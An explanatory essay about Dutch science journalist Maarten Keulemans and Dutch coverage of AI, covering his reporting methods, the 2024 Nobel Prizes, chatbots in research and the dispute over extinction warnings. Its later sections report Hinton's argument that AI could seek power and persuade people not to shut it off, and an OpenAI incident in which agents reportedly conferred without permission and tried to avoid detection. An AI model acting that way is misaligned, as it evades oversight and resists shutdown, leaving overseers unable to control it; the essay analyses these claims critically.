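# Maarten Keulemans's reporting on generative AI and its risks in de Volkskrant

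## Who Maarten Keulemans is and how he works

Maarten Keulemans is a Dutch science journalist at the national daily de Volkskrant. Most of his work concerns medicine, the social sciences and research in general, but he has also written about artificial intelligence: what chatbots can do, how scientists use AI, the 2024 Nobel Prizes, and the researchers who warn that the technology could end in catastrophe. *Return to paradigm* (Audier, 2013), a master's thesis on press coverage of a Dutch research fraud, groups de Volkskrant with its competitor NRC Handelsblad as quality papers with highly educated readers and a lot of room for opinion. De Volkskrant has its own science desk, whose journalists cover research full time.

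A few terms recur in his AI coverage. Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other material after learning patterns from very large collections of examples. A chatbot is a program, such as ChatGPT, that answers in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which are neural networks trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units whose connection strengths change during training. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future.

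### From Delta to de Volkskrant

Keulemans described his education in a Substack post of October 2026, *Oeps, ik ben een identiteitsfraudeur!* ("Oops, I'm an identity fraudster!"). He passed the first-year examination in cultural anthropology and switched to history, but took nearly all his electives in anthropology. His only degree, from Leiden, is in social and economic history. He had a thesis supervisor from each discipline, and argued in his thesis that much of what people now take for African voodoo, such as sticking pins into dolls, is old European superstition. The thesis earned a nine out of ten and a prize. As a young editor he worked at *Delta*, the newspaper of the technical university in Delft, where a question he asked a professor later inspired a publication by that professor in *Science*. By then, or soon after, he had given up any thought of an academic career and wanted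 to be in the newspaper instead.

He gives no years for any of this. The firmest early date is 7 December 2012, when de Volkskrant printed his opinion piece *Stapel werd niet door de media bewierookt* ("The media did not glorify Stapel") and identified him as head of the science desk. Others have held that job too. An undated speaker profile from the World Science Festival, *Martijn van Calmthout*, calls Keulemans's colleague Van Calmthout chief science editor. More recent descriptions of Keulemans call him *wetenschapsredacteur*, a Dutch word that covers both reporting and editing on a science desk. Outside the paper he made Exit Mundi, a website and book about ways the world might end.

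In October 2026 the magazine HP/De Tijd reported in *Stel je niet zo aan* (2026) that Keulemans had for years claimed to have completed two university degrees, both with honours, when he has one. It also said that this degree and his thesis prize are real. Keulemans replied that he had worded the claim too loosely, and he denies deliberately misleading anyone.

### Counting and checking: the articles of 2012

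On his profile at Journa, an index of journalists' work, Maarten Keulemans quotes the Victorian statistician Francis Galton: "Whenever and wherever you can, count." Two pieces from 2012 show how he follows this advice and where he has fallen short of it.

The first, about flexible data analysis, appeared on 7 July 2012 under the headline "Doping voor de data is overal" (doping for data is everywhere). Researchers usually call a finding significant when chance alone would produce a result at least that strong less than five per cent of the time. But someone who can choose among many outcomes, subgroups and calculations has many chances to get such a result. If a researcher runs twenty independent tests on effects that do not exist, the probability that at least one comes out significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Reporting only the test that worked is then enough to mislead, even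 if all the data are real. Keulemans put the conclusion strongly, writing that scientists find evidence for whatever hypothesis they want to support.

An unsigned reply, *Datamassage of feitenmassage?* (2012) ("Massaging data or massaging facts?"), followed in October on a website whose address contains the name of Daniël Lakens, then a lecturer in psychology in Eindhoven. The critic accused Keulemans of doing what he held against the scientists: starting with a thesis and finding cases to fit it. One of these cases was a study by a researcher named Van Schayk, who had blown up a single significant and probably accidental result into a whole article. Keulemans had asked three independent experts to examine that study. He had not asked for a similar check of Leslie John's survey of psychologists about their own questionable practices, whose conclusions suited his argument. The critic considered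 John's paper much the worse of the two.

This last point is the most serious. A newspaper article has to use examples, and choosing telling ones isn't a serious fault as long as other evidence supports the general claim. Here John's survey was part of that evidence, so it needed checking by the three experts at least as much as Van Schayk's study did. Checking work one doubts while accepting work one likes without scrutiny is a common bias, and it is hard to notice in oneself.

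Lakens's own counter-evidence was weaker. He argued that most of the work in a good journal is robust because researchers repeat their own studies and those of others, which was optimistic. When a large collaboration led by the American psychologist Brian Nosek repeated a hundred published psychology experiments, fewer than half of the original findings held up, according to results reported in 2015. Lakens took a more measured position later in 2012. In the de Volkskrant article *Levelt maakt ten onrechte gehakt van ons* (Van Hintum, 2012), he said that scientists were not sloppy but did often make their stories prettier, much as people touch up photographs, and that the remedy was systematic replication. He and Keulemans therefore largely agreed that there was a problem but disagreed about its size. Later evidence supports Keulemans's view of its size better than his own method in July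 2012 did.

He does not seem to have answered the post publicly, but in December he answered a related charge from another psychologist. The charge followed the case of Diederik Stapel, a celebrated professor of social psychology in Tilburg who had invented the data for dozens of papers. Gerben van Kleef, a professor of social psychology in Amsterdam, had written in de Volkskrant that the media first trumpeted the trivial studies everyone was now laughing at, and that sloppy science and shoddy journalism keep each other alive.

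Keulemans searched the archives and reported that, in the twelve years before the scandal, Stapel's name appeared fifteen times in four quality newspapers combined. Thirteen of those mentions had nothing to do with his findings. Trouw, NRC and de Volkskrant had covered only one of his studies as news, a paper in *Science* on how a messy environment encourages discrimination. (Thirteen mentions plus three news reports make sixteen, so either a figure is slightly off or one of the papers left out Stapel's name.) Keulemans wrote that the quality papers had distrusted the notorious claim that meat eaters are more selfish and had kept it out of print, although it briefly appeared on their websites through the feed of the news agency ANP.

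Audier reports that the science desk of de Volkskrant said afterwards it had not entirely trusted the press release about meat eaters, but the paper's internet desk had put the story online the day the release came out. Keulemans's defence therefore works for science desks, which is how he framed it, but less well for newspapers as a whole. Van Kleef had also complained more broadly about flashy studies in "various media", and Keulemans's search for one man's name in four newspapers cannot settle whether that complaint was justified.

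Still, the piece is a fair sample of how he argues. He takes a claim that everybody seems to believe, looks for something in it to count, and reports the number even when it only partly supports his case. He conceded that journalists leave out nuance, citing research in which half of all newspaper articles on science presented the findings too favourably. He then cited the same research against the scientists, since 47 per cent of press releases also did this and 40 per cent of the abstracts of scientific papers cut corners.

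### A year and a half in a Leiden laboratory

Ten years later, Keulemans tested a claim by waiting to see how the research turned out. For *Eén vaccin voor elk coronavirus* ("One vaccine for every coronavirus"), published on 26 March 2022, he followed a team at Leiden University Medical Center that wanted a vaccine against all coronaviruses, including future ones. The idea for the story came from his editor-in-chief, who pictured breakthroughs and the first cured patients. The laboratory's one condition was that the newspaper not reveal results early, since groups in the United States, Singapore and elsewhere were pursuing the same goal.

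Keulemans first met the lead researcher, Ramon Arens, in July 2020. The vaccines then in development showed the immune system the whole spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. Arens and his doctoral student Iris Pardieck wanted to show it only epitopes, fragments of ten to twenty building blocks that are characteristic of the virus. If they picked fragments that many coronaviruses share, a vaccinated body might recognise the whole family. By February 2021, all five epitopes Pardieck had tested in mice had produced antibodies. Arens was elated and said that if the mice were also protected, the work could go straight to a large pharmaceutical company.

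Keulemans then reminds his readers that nobody had yet infected a vaccinated mouse with the real virus. The order of events matters because an ordinary news report written that week would have had five good results and a confident professor. In April, Pardieck told her group that the antibodies did a poor job of stopping the virus in cultured kidney cells. In May, the researchers infected vaccinated mice that carried the human version of the receptor the virus uses, and the animals began to die. Pardieck said the vaccine produced antibodies but did not protect, and admitted she had shed a tear over it.

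In October, the researchers were surprised to find that all ten mice in one vaccinated group had survived. The mice had been losing weight, but began to regain it just before the limit at which the researchers put an animal down. Their vaccine contained an epitope that activates a type of T cell, an immune cell that destroys infected cells, whereas the original plan had relied on antibodies. Three injections were needed, as half of the mice that received two died. The same epitope occurs in other coronaviruses, from the SARS virus of 2002 to the omicron variant. This revived the old hope, though in a form Arens had not planned. *Nature Communications*, the journal he was aiming for, published the work later in 2022.

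Keulemans uses experts differently here than in the July 2012 article. He quotes people from the laboratory and does not bring in outsiders to judge the work. He lets later experiments correct what the researchers said earlier, which works remarkably well in the case of the antibodies. He also restates the findings in his own words, calling the antibodies in effect good for nothing, which is blunter than anything the researchers said. For readers who don't know biology, he compares epitopes to fingerprints and the synthetic proteins that hold them to necklaces on which one can string beads. He gives the failures, including the dead mice, as much room as the success, and tells his readers that his editor's picture of science had been wrong.

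The arrangement's weakness shows at the end of the article, where there was no further experiment to wait for. Arens suggests future uses for patients who cannot make good antibodies, and the article then mentions precision vaccines and better cancer treatments. An outside immunologist might have pointed out that these hopes are based on ten mice.

Both ways of working need something to check against, either an archive or the next round of an experiment. A journalist can check claims about what a chatbot can do today, but mostly can't check forecasts of what AI will do to humanity. For those, he depends far more on which experts he calls and how hard he questions them.

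### What counts as his record

Journa lists 1,274 articles under his name, the latest from February 2025, so it is a fair measure of his output up to then but doesn't cover the nearly two years since. De Volkskrant restricts much of its journalism to subscribers. Other readers often see only a headline and a few introductory lines, which are weak evidence of what a reporter thinks because newspaper editors commonly write them. Keulemans's post about his degree is free to read on Substack.

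His posts on X are also open, but people dispute whether they are part of his journalism. In July 2026 the pollster Maurice de Hond, whom Keulemans had criticised on X, filed a complaint with the Dutch press council. In *Klacht tegen journalist Maarten Keulemans*, De Hond (2026) argued that the posts carry journalistic authority because Keulemans presents himself to more than 50,000 followers as science editor of de Volkskrant, and that the council's code applies on every platform. By De Hond's account, the paper's chief editor had replied that he ignored X completely and considered what happened there irrelevant. The council appears to have published no ruling as of early December 2026. Keulemans has described his own tweets about his studies as half joking and too loosely written, which is a good reason to give a stray post less weight than an article that has passed through the science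 desk.

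## What he says generative AI can do, from ChatGPT to the 2024 Nobel Prizes

No article by Keulemans on chatbots, AI in research or the 2024 Nobel Prizes has turned up in freely readable sources. Journa lists his pieces by date but without headlines. What he thinks of generative AI, and whether his view has changed, therefore remains unknown.

On 8 October 2024 the Nobel Prize in Physics went to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks. A day later, half of the chemistry prize went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of the AI company Google DeepMind, and the other half to the American biochemist David Baker. The prizes were a difficult subject for any science desk because most newspaper readers knew AI as ChatGPT, then almost two years old, and the prize-winning work looks very little like it.

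### Hopfield's network

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awards both prizes. Its popular account of the physics prize, *De använde fysiken för att hitta mönster i information* (2024) ("They used physics to find patterns in information"), describes Hopfield's contribution as a structure that can store and recreate information. He published it in 1982. A network of five units is enough to show how it works.

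The units can be pictured as five pixels, each white (+1) or black (−1), and the pattern to store might be (+1, −1, +1, +1, −1). Hopfield's rule sets the connection between each pair of pixels to the product of their values in the pattern, which is +1 if they match and −1 if they differ. When several patterns are stored, each connection is the sum of that pair's products across all of them.

If the first pixel is now turned black, the network can correct it. To update a pixel, the network multiplies the value of every other pixel by its connection to this one, adds up the results and keeps only the sign. For the first pixel the sum is +4, so it turns white again. For each of the others, three of the four terms favour its current value, so it doesn't change. This restores the picture without any input identifying the wrong pixel.

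Hopfield could show that this works in general because he borrowed a quantity from physics, the energy:

E = −Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

Here sᵢ is the value of pixel i, wᵢⱼ is the connection between pixels i and j, and the sum runs over all pairs. The damaged pattern has an energy of −2 and the restored one an energy of −10. An update can never raise the energy, so the network settles at a low point, and the storage rule puts low points at the stored patterns. The same formula is used in what physicists call spin models, which describe magnetic materials whose atoms act as tiny magnets pointing up or down.

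If too many pixels are damaged, the network settles on the photographic negative, which has the same energy as the original. A large network can also reliably hold only about 14 random patterns for every 100 units. Beyond that, it tends to settle on mixtures that were never stored.

### Hinton's Boltzmann machine

Hopfield's network can return only what somebody put into it. Hinton, who later became more widely known for his warnings about AI, wanted a network that would learn the patterns in a set of examples. He developed the Boltzmann machine with David Ackley and Terrence Sejnowski, and they published its learning method in 1985.

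The machine keeps Hopfield's energy but adds chance. Its units flip at random, and in the long run the probability of finding the network in a given state is proportional to e^(−E/T), a formula that the nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann used for gases. T is a temperature, which sets the amount of randomness. In the five-pixel example, with T at 1, the stored pattern is e⁸ (about 3,000) times as probable as the damaged one. The machine has visible units that hold the data, such as the pixels of an image, and hidden units that can come to represent features several pixels share.

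Training consists of two measurements and a correction. First the researcher fixes the visible units to real examples and records how often each pair of units agrees. Then the network runs freely, and the researcher records the same thing again. The correction to each connection is

Δwᵢⱼ = η (⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩data − ⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩free)

where the angle brackets stand for averages and η sets the size of the step. If two units agree more often with real data than when the network runs freely, their connection becomes stronger. If they agree less often, it becomes weaker. After many rounds the difference shrinks towards zero, and the network running by itself then produces new patterns with much the same statistics as the examples. That makes it an early piece of generative AI. It was also painfully slow, because each correction requires long random runs.

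Chatbots learn differently. Their developers measure the error in each predicted piece of text and trace it back through the layers of the network to adjust the connections. Hinton also helped to popularize this method, but it is separate from the Boltzmann machine. The Dutch physics site Quantum Universe writes in *Nobelprijs voor kunstmatige intelligentie* that the laureates' work forms the basis of systems such as ChatGPT. That is fair as a description of how the field developed, but a reader could easily take it to mean, incorrectly, that ChatGPT contains one of the two networks.

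### Whether it was physics

Many people objected that the prize had gone to the wrong science. Berloff and Laussy, in *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2024*, called it the first physics prize to go far outside the field's usual subjects and honour a topic in computer science. A blog post from the German Lamarr Institute, *Thoughts about the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024), defended the award by arguing that practical uses of AI are revolutionising many aspects of daily life. This does not answer the objection, because the critics did not dispute that neural networks matter, and many important inventions have nothing to do with physics.

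The Dutch physics journal NTvN gave a better defence in *Pioniers van kunstmatige intelligentie met oog voor natuurkunde* ("Pioneers of artificial intelligence with an eye for physics"), which says the two men made their breakthrough by using the analogy with spin models. That is correct, and the analogy is more than a loose comparison. Hopfield's energy is the energy of a spin model, and Hinton's probabilities are those of statistical physics. The committee could defend its choice, but the critics had a point, because the award rests on two claims, that the work is physics and that it led to today's AI, and different parts of the work support them. The two networks are close to physics but rather far from current chatbots. The error-tracing method, which is close to chatbots, owes much less to physics.

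### Predicting proteins and designing them

The chemistry prize raised less doubt about whether the work belonged to the field. A protein is a chain of amino acids, generally of 20 kinds, that folds into a shape that largely determines its function. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids from a gene, but finding the shape by experiment may take years. There are too many possible shapes for a computer to try them all. Even if each link in a chain of 100 could take only three positions, there would be 3¹⁰⁰ shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷.

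AlphaFold, the program that Hassabis and Jumper's team built, predicts a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids. The 2020 version starts by collecting similar chains from other species. If two distant positions on the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to fit the other. The neural network combines such clues with what it has learned from known structures, then predicts the positions of the atoms and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

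Researchers could test this unusually well. Physics Today's *Chemistry Nobel honors protein design and modeling* explains that every two years since 1994 they have held CASP, a contest that scores predictions from 0 to 100 by comparing them with experimental observations. The organisers use structures that aren't yet public, so nobody can look up the answer. In 2020 AlphaFold's median score was about 92.

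Even so, claims about AlphaFold varied. In Leiden University's *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to an AI model* (2024), Remus Dame, a professor of molecular and cellular chemistry, said that AlphaFold made complex experiments unnecessary. His colleague Gerard van Westen, a professor of artificial intelligence and medicinal chemistry, said in the same piece that such programs would not replace existing methods. Van Westen's view is safer, because many proteins move between shapes or have loose parts with no fixed shape, and a predicted structure can miss this. AlphaFold also depends on decades of laboratory work, since it was trained on the Protein Data Bank, where scientists deposit the structures they have determined.

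Leiden's headline also leaves out Baker. The Dutch chemical society, KNCV, was more careful. Its *Nobelprijs Chemie voor eiwitvouwende computers* ("Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein-folding computers") credited AI with half of the prize and described Baker's work as exactly the reverse of AlphaFold's. Baker begins with a shape he wants and looks for a chain that will fold into it. His program Rosetta tries different amino acids and calculates which combination holds the shape with the least energy. The laboratory then makes the protein and checks whether it folded as planned. In 2003 this produced Top7, a protein of 93 amino acids with a fold that nobody had seen in nature. Rosetta did this without neural networks, which Baker's group took up later.

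Leslie Vosshall, a neuroscientist who has used Rosetta, said in Science News' *Work on protein structure and design wins the 2024 chemistry Nobel* (2024) that what once took decades or forever can now take a minute. That doesn't include making and testing the protein. Vosshall is also vice president of the institute that funds Baker, so she isn't a neutral source.

For de Volkskrant's coverage of the chemistry prize, Van Westen told the paper that chemists use software much as people use ChatGPT to generate new texts, giving it a protein and asking for a molecule that fits like a key in a lock. Leiden University repeats the quotation without naming the reporter, so nothing connects it to Keulemans. The comparison explains drug design well to lay readers, since many different molecules might work. It suits AlphaFold less well, because a question about a protein's shape, unlike a request for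 a poem, often has a single right answer, and an experiment can show that the program got it wrong.

### Nasrullah and Van der Maas

The argument is harder to settle for chatbots, and two Dutch writers took nearly opposite sides of it in 2026. Ilyaz Nasrullah, a digital strategist and columnist for the newspaper Trouw, wrote *Dit is AI* ("This is AI"), subtitled "the false promise of artificial intelligence". He holds that people greatly overestimate what AI can do. According to the summary of the book in NPO Radio 1's *Kunstmatige intelligentie belooft veel* ("Artificial intelligence promises a lot"), he warns against trusting systems that give convincing answers without understanding what they say. In HP/De Tijd's *De AI-bubbel* (2026), an interview published in August, he also complained that politicians, the media and business are far too uncritical. He told the magazine that his message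 wasn't popular, but asked whether he should passively watch hundreds of billions disappear into speculative technology.

Han van der Maas, a psychologist who directs the Institute for Advanced Study at the University of Amsterdam, was bewildered after using a chatbot for his own research. In *Wat als AI heel goed in wetenschap blijkt te zijn?* ("What if AI turns out to be really good at science?"), an October 2026 column for the university's magazine Folia, he counts himself among the "fools" who give AI truly intelligent tasks. He had asked Claude, the chatbot of the American company Anthropic, for a computer simulation to test an explanation of a pattern in reading data. Claude replied that a mathematical approach was also possible. He told it to go ahead, and the mathematical model was ready by the time he had finished a game of online speed chess.

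The next suggestion was to fit the model directly to data, which Van der Maas had. Two games later, Claude had written an algorithm and applied it, and after one more game it had produced an article in the format that psychology journals use. Van der Maas typed that it was top work. Claude replied that the fit was "at best mediocre", some assumptions were dubious, and other models might do better. He told it to put that in the discussion section and shorten the article. The whole process had taken about three hours, and he had written none of the article himself.

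He has not sent the article to a journal, because he doesn't know who the author is or what will happen if everybody starts doing this. Colleagues of his are producing papers the same way. He compares the situation to the first covid lockdown in March 2020, when universities also had to improvise, and thinks the master's thesis has lost its elevated status.

His story is good evidence that a chatbot can carry a small research project from question to manuscript, but much weaker evidence that the result is worth having, since nobody has reviewed the paper and its discussion section is lukewarm. Chatbots also make the selective reporting that Keulemans wrote about in July 2012 much easier, since trying another model now takes only as long as a game of chess. Van der Maas avoided this by keeping the criticism in, but nothing required him to.

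The rest of Van der Maas's case comes from mathematics. He points to OpenAI's work on one of the seven Millennium problems and to the hundreds of other open problems for which the company then published solutions. The figures support him, with some qualification. Retraction Watch, in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026), reported solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It therefore solved or made progress on about one in eleven, which is remarkable for problems that mathematicians had left unsolved.

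Given this, Nasrullah's claim that people greatly overestimate AI's abilities no longer holds as a general statement about late 2026. His claim that AI lacks understanding is harder to test. If he means that it fails on problems unlike any in its training material, the mathematics is strong evidence against him. If he means that something is missing however good the answers are, no number of solved problems can refute him, but then we can infer little from its absence about what the systems can do. His worry about money is a separate matter, because investors can overpay for a technology that works.

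His warning about trust has held up best. A proof that a computer has checked step by step is correct whether or not the system that wrote it understood anything. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) found that about 45 per cent of OpenAI's papers came with code for such a check. Most of what people ask chatbots for can't be checked this way. A summary, a piece of medical advice or a model of reading data can be fluent and wrong.

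Van der Maas distinguishes fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and skill. He thinks AI is already superhuman in crystallised intelligence and still seems weaker than people in fluid intelligence, though he adds that this human advantage is shrinking fast. But he also says that the mathematical problems required deep insight and enormous creativity, which would normally count as fluid abilities. Either the human advantage has shrunk more than he allows, or much apparent creativity comes from knowing an enormous amount.

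Dutch experts in general are also sharply divided over the role generative AI should have in science, according to a report by the Rathenau Institute, which studies science and technology for the Dutch parliament. Monterie (2026) described the report in *Diepe verdeeldheid over generatieve ai in de wetenschap* ("Deep division over generative AI in science"). The institute's researchers urged everyone involved to make choices soon. Van der Maas thinks one can't write new rules in the middle of a transition.

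Academics at Tilburg University are already discussing how to supervise AI in research. In *De wetenschapper krijgt een nieuwe rol* ("The scientist gets a new role"), Baijens (2026) reported on 2 December that linked AI programs can now take over every step of a study, from forming the hypothesis to presenting the conclusions. Marie Šafář Postma, a professor in Tilburg's department of intelligent systems, asked how research can stay transparent and checkable. The philosopher Erica Celine Yu wondered whether there will be enough trained scientists to check the growing number of publications. They want to develop their own AI systems, partly because publicly funded researchers are not guaranteed to keep their current access to knowledge.

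## How he reports AI researchers' warnings of catastrophe

Keulemans's website Exit Mundi, which collected scenarios for the end of the world, was online by 2006, long before ChatGPT. That year a reviewer in News & Review found an "almost demented glee" in its accounts of how the earth might become barren, flooded or reduced to cosmic debris. The review, also titled *Exit Mundi*, mentions comet strikes, black holes, mass sterility and zombies, but not artificial intelligence. The closest scenario it mentions is "nano-carnivores", presumably the old idea of microscopic robots that copy themselves by eating everything around them.

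In *Exit Mundi* (2020), a thread on the forum MetaFilter, a user recommended the website of that name as the original home of the existential-risk "superfan", but added that nobody had updated it in years. Another user replied that people in Silicon Valley liked to worry in public about malevolent AI while commuting alone for 45 minutes in petrol cars. Critics of AI warnings now often make the same complaint, that a spectacular future disaster distracts from ordinary present ones.

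No article under Keulemans's name about the AI warnings of 2023 or the renewed alarm of September 2026 has turned up in freely readable sources, nor has any published criticism of his AI coverage, so how he treats the subject remains unknown. Exit Mundi doesn't reveal his view of AI, because somebody who writes cheerfully about zombies may find all doomsday talk entertaining, or may have thought harder than most people about which dangers are real. Other Dutch media left a clearer record of the dispute over the warnings.

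### The spring of 2023

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter about AI. The signatories asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. They worried about propaganda and job losses as well as loss of control over civilisation, so someone could sign the letter without believing that AI would kill people.

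Thousands of people signed the letter, including Elon Musk. The IT magazine Computable named signatories its Dutch and Belgian readers might know: the Brussels AI researcher Luc Steels, the Delft ethicist Jeroen van den Hoven, Christoph Weniger of the University of Amsterdam and Jeroen Franse, a machine-learning specialist at the bank ABN Amro. Familiar names make the story more relevant to those readers, but they are little guide to who has studied the danger. Weniger, for example, is an astrophysicist. The magazine also listed the head of DeepMind as a supporter, which seems to be a mistake, because Demis Hassabis signed a later statement but not this letter.

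Two researchers at Eindhoven University of Technology, Wim Nuijten and Daniel Kapitan, supported the pause in *AI has the potential to save humanity*, an article in the university's magazine, *Cursor*. The full headline adds that AI could also wipe humanity out. The article opens less dramatically, with the European Union's AI Act, which members of the European Parliament were still working on while systems such as GPT-4 developed rapidly. This opening makes the pause easier to agree with than the headline does, and it is probably the most useful introduction for European readers, because it shifts the question from the end of humanity to whether the rules will be ready in time.

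Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks would win him a Nobel Prize the following year, announced in early May that he was leaving Google. According to Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he said he was leaving partly because he was 75 and partly because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence.

At the end of that month Hinton signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, another American organisation. The one-sentence statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Unlike the March letter, it doesn't call on AI companies to stop any of their work. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it.

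### Hinton's reasons

The statement contains no argument, but Hinton gave one in interviews and talks that spring. The human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. He put the largest language models of the time at about a trillion at most, yet they held far more general knowledge than any one person. He concluded that their way of learning might be better than the brain's.

He then pointed out that a program can run as many identical copies. Each copy can learn from different material, and because the copies have the same connections, they can combine what they have learned by sharing the changes to their connection strengths. People have to pass on knowledge through speech and writing, which is far slower.

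Hinton also argued that an AI system could come to seek power without anyone designing it to. A system with a goal will often do better if it first sets itself smaller goals, and gaining more control over its surroundings helps with almost any goal. He did not think people could rely on switching such a system off, because a machine that had read everything ever written about manipulation could talk them out of it.

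Some of these steps are stronger than others. Software can indeed be copied. The comparison of size is weaker, since a child learns to speak from perhaps a hundred million words or fewer while a large language model needs trillions, which suggests that the brain is still the more efficient learner in at least one important respect. In 2023, the argument about goals depended on systems that hardly existed, because most chatbots answered a question and stopped. It has become more relevant now that companies let AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, use other software and the internet. But seeking a bit more access to finish a task is very different from killing everyone, and Hinton's reasoning doesn't show how likely a system is to go from one to the other.

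### Gebru, Dobbe and the harms of the present

The sharpest reply to the March letter came within days from DAIR, a research institute founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. DAIR's researchers called the letter's risks hypothetical and blamed the interest in them on longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is among the most important moral tasks of our time. They considered longtermism a dangerous ideology because it ignored harm that AI was already doing. They said companies were exploiting workers and taking data on an enormous scale to build products that enriched a few of them. They also said the rapid spread of synthetic text and images was reproducing old forms of oppression and damaging the supply of reliable information, and that very few people were gaining power.

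DAIR also regarded warnings of extinction as a kind of publicity. Such warnings imply that a company's product is very powerful, and investors may pay more attention to that than to the danger.

In the Netherlands, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology took up Gebru's case against Hinton, telling Computable that Hinton's attitude was hypocritical. Gebru had worked on AI ethics at Google, where she and her colleagues raised concerns about large models. She lost her job there, though Google maintained that she had resigned. Hinton, who also worked at Google, did not stand up for her. Dobbe was bothered most that Hinton had since told CNN that such concerns were less existential than his own about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

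Dobbe's complaint is about Hinton's conduct, and Hinton could be right about superintelligence even if he let Gebru down. But the complaint matters a great deal for journalism, because if reporters listen to a famous man in 2023 after largely ignoring a less famous woman who warned about the same companies earlier, readers will get a distorted idea of what experts worry about.

The claim about publicity fits the company heads who signed a statement that required no sacrifice from them. It fits the March letter badly, because a real pause would have lost the leading laboratories money and time, and it hardly fits a man who gave up his position at Google. Attention to extinction may distract from present harm more in a newspaper than in a government. A front page has room for only a few stories, whereas a law that makes companies open their systems to inspection could help against both kinds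 of harm.

Sceptics who doubted that such systems were near had a stronger case in 2023 than they do now, because they could point to chatbots that failed at simple sums. After the mathematics that OpenAI's model produced in October 2026, a journalist can no longer dismiss machines that outdo experts at difficult intellectual work as science fiction. The more important disagreement now is whether people can control them, which was at the centre of the Dutch argument in September.

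### Ten per cent

The alarm that month began when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic. In a post on X, he wrote that "they" were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. *Verliezen we de controle over AI?* ("Are we losing control of AI?"), published by the Dutch current affairs programme EenVandaag on 11 September 2026, added that colleagues of his had replied with an estimated chance of more than 10 per cent that AI could wipe out all people within ten years.

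*Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) cited Hinton's own, already familiar estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of human extinction within three decades. That is quite different from a 10 per cent chance within ten years. If the risk were 10 per cent in every decade, the chance of surviving thirty years would be 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. The risk over thirty years would then be 27 per cent, well above the top of Hinton's range. Nobody said that the risk would stay the same from one decade to the next, so this only shows how much the period matters. A headline that gives the percentage without the number of years therefore omits an essential part of the claim.

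On 10 September Alexander Klöpping, who often explains technology on Dutch television, talked about the chance of extinction on the talk show *Eva*. He said, without naming a source, that some scientists even had a specific prediction. A group of critics then wrote a letter to the magazine *Vrij Nederland*. They assumed he meant an Anthropic employee who had put the chance at about 10 per cent, and wrote that there is never any basis for the number, however hard one looks.

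They are right that nobody can calculate the probability of catastrophe. A weather forecaster who gives a 10 per cent chance of rain can look back at many similar days and count how often it rained. There are no earlier cases of superintelligence to count, so the figure expresses how strongly somebody believes a catastrophe will happen. Keulemans likes to quote Galton's advice to count whenever possible, but here a number gives the false impression that somebody has counted.

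The number still has some value, as long as readers know whose opinion it is. People who reply to a colleague's farewell post are a poor sample, because those who disagree have good reason to keep quiet. Katja Grace and colleagues used a better sample in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which surveyed nearly 2,800 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median answer was a 5 or 10 per cent chance, depending on the wording of the question, of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Researchers who build AI aren't necessarily good at predicting its effects, so the survey doesn't measure the danger, but it does show that the worry goes well beyond a few people at Anthropic. The lack of a calculation is just as much a problem for anyone who is confident that the chance is close to zero.

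### Escape or bad monitoring

Klöpping had also described an incident at OpenAI. He said that AI agents conferred on their own initiative, although they were not supposed to, and "panicked" at the thought that people might catch them, until the company shut them down. The critics objected to this language, which portrays software as a person. They have a good point about "panicked", which claims knowledge of what the software felt. But the claim that the agents communicated when they weren't supposed to describes their behavior and can be checked against logs.

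The letter in Vrij Nederland suggests instead that perhaps nothing had escaped and OpenAI simply lacked good monitoring tools. Even an advanced agent needs ordinary technical infrastructure that people can control, such as a network connection or permission to call other software. The critics added that OpenAI stopped the experiment when it discovered what was going on.

This is a good answer to the picture of a creature on the loose. It is less convincing as reassurance, because people can only cut a connection if they notice in time that they should. Bad monitoring is itself a partial loss of control, even if the agents want nothing and the damage is small, because a company can't fully control agents when it can't see what they are doing.

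The critics spoke openly about their own difficulties. Felienne Hermans, a professor of computer science education at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, had joked in a group chat that they were on "Klöpping duty" again, having to repair the damage after one of his appearances. Scientists who often appear in the media risk losing their colleagues' respect, and some would support the letter only anonymously. This makes it harder for a journalist to give both sides equal room, since the people most willing to talk may not be the ones who know most.

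### The rest of the coverage

EenVandaag took a practical approach. In the second half of its headline it promised to tell readers what they can do about AI, and in the introduction it said that this is a lot. It asked the Dutch technology expert Jarno Duursma whether the worries were justified, and he replied that even he found it nerve-racking, "so that says something". Readers would learn more from his reasons than from his reaction. EenVandaag also mentioned that the physicist Stephen Hawking had given the same warning, but he died in 2018 and never saw any of the systems in question.

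Four days later, Nieuws.nl's business section ran *Opnieuw waarschuwt AI-onderzoeker dat AI mensheid kan uitroeien* (2026) ("AI researcher again warns that AI can wipe out humanity"), an ANP and Reuters wire story about a former Google DeepMind employee. A second person with the same opinion adds little unless he has different evidence, but the word "again" makes the warnings seem cumulative. A warning about AI can reach readers through ANP's feed before any science journalist has looked at it, a route Keulemans knows from the story about selfish meat eaters.

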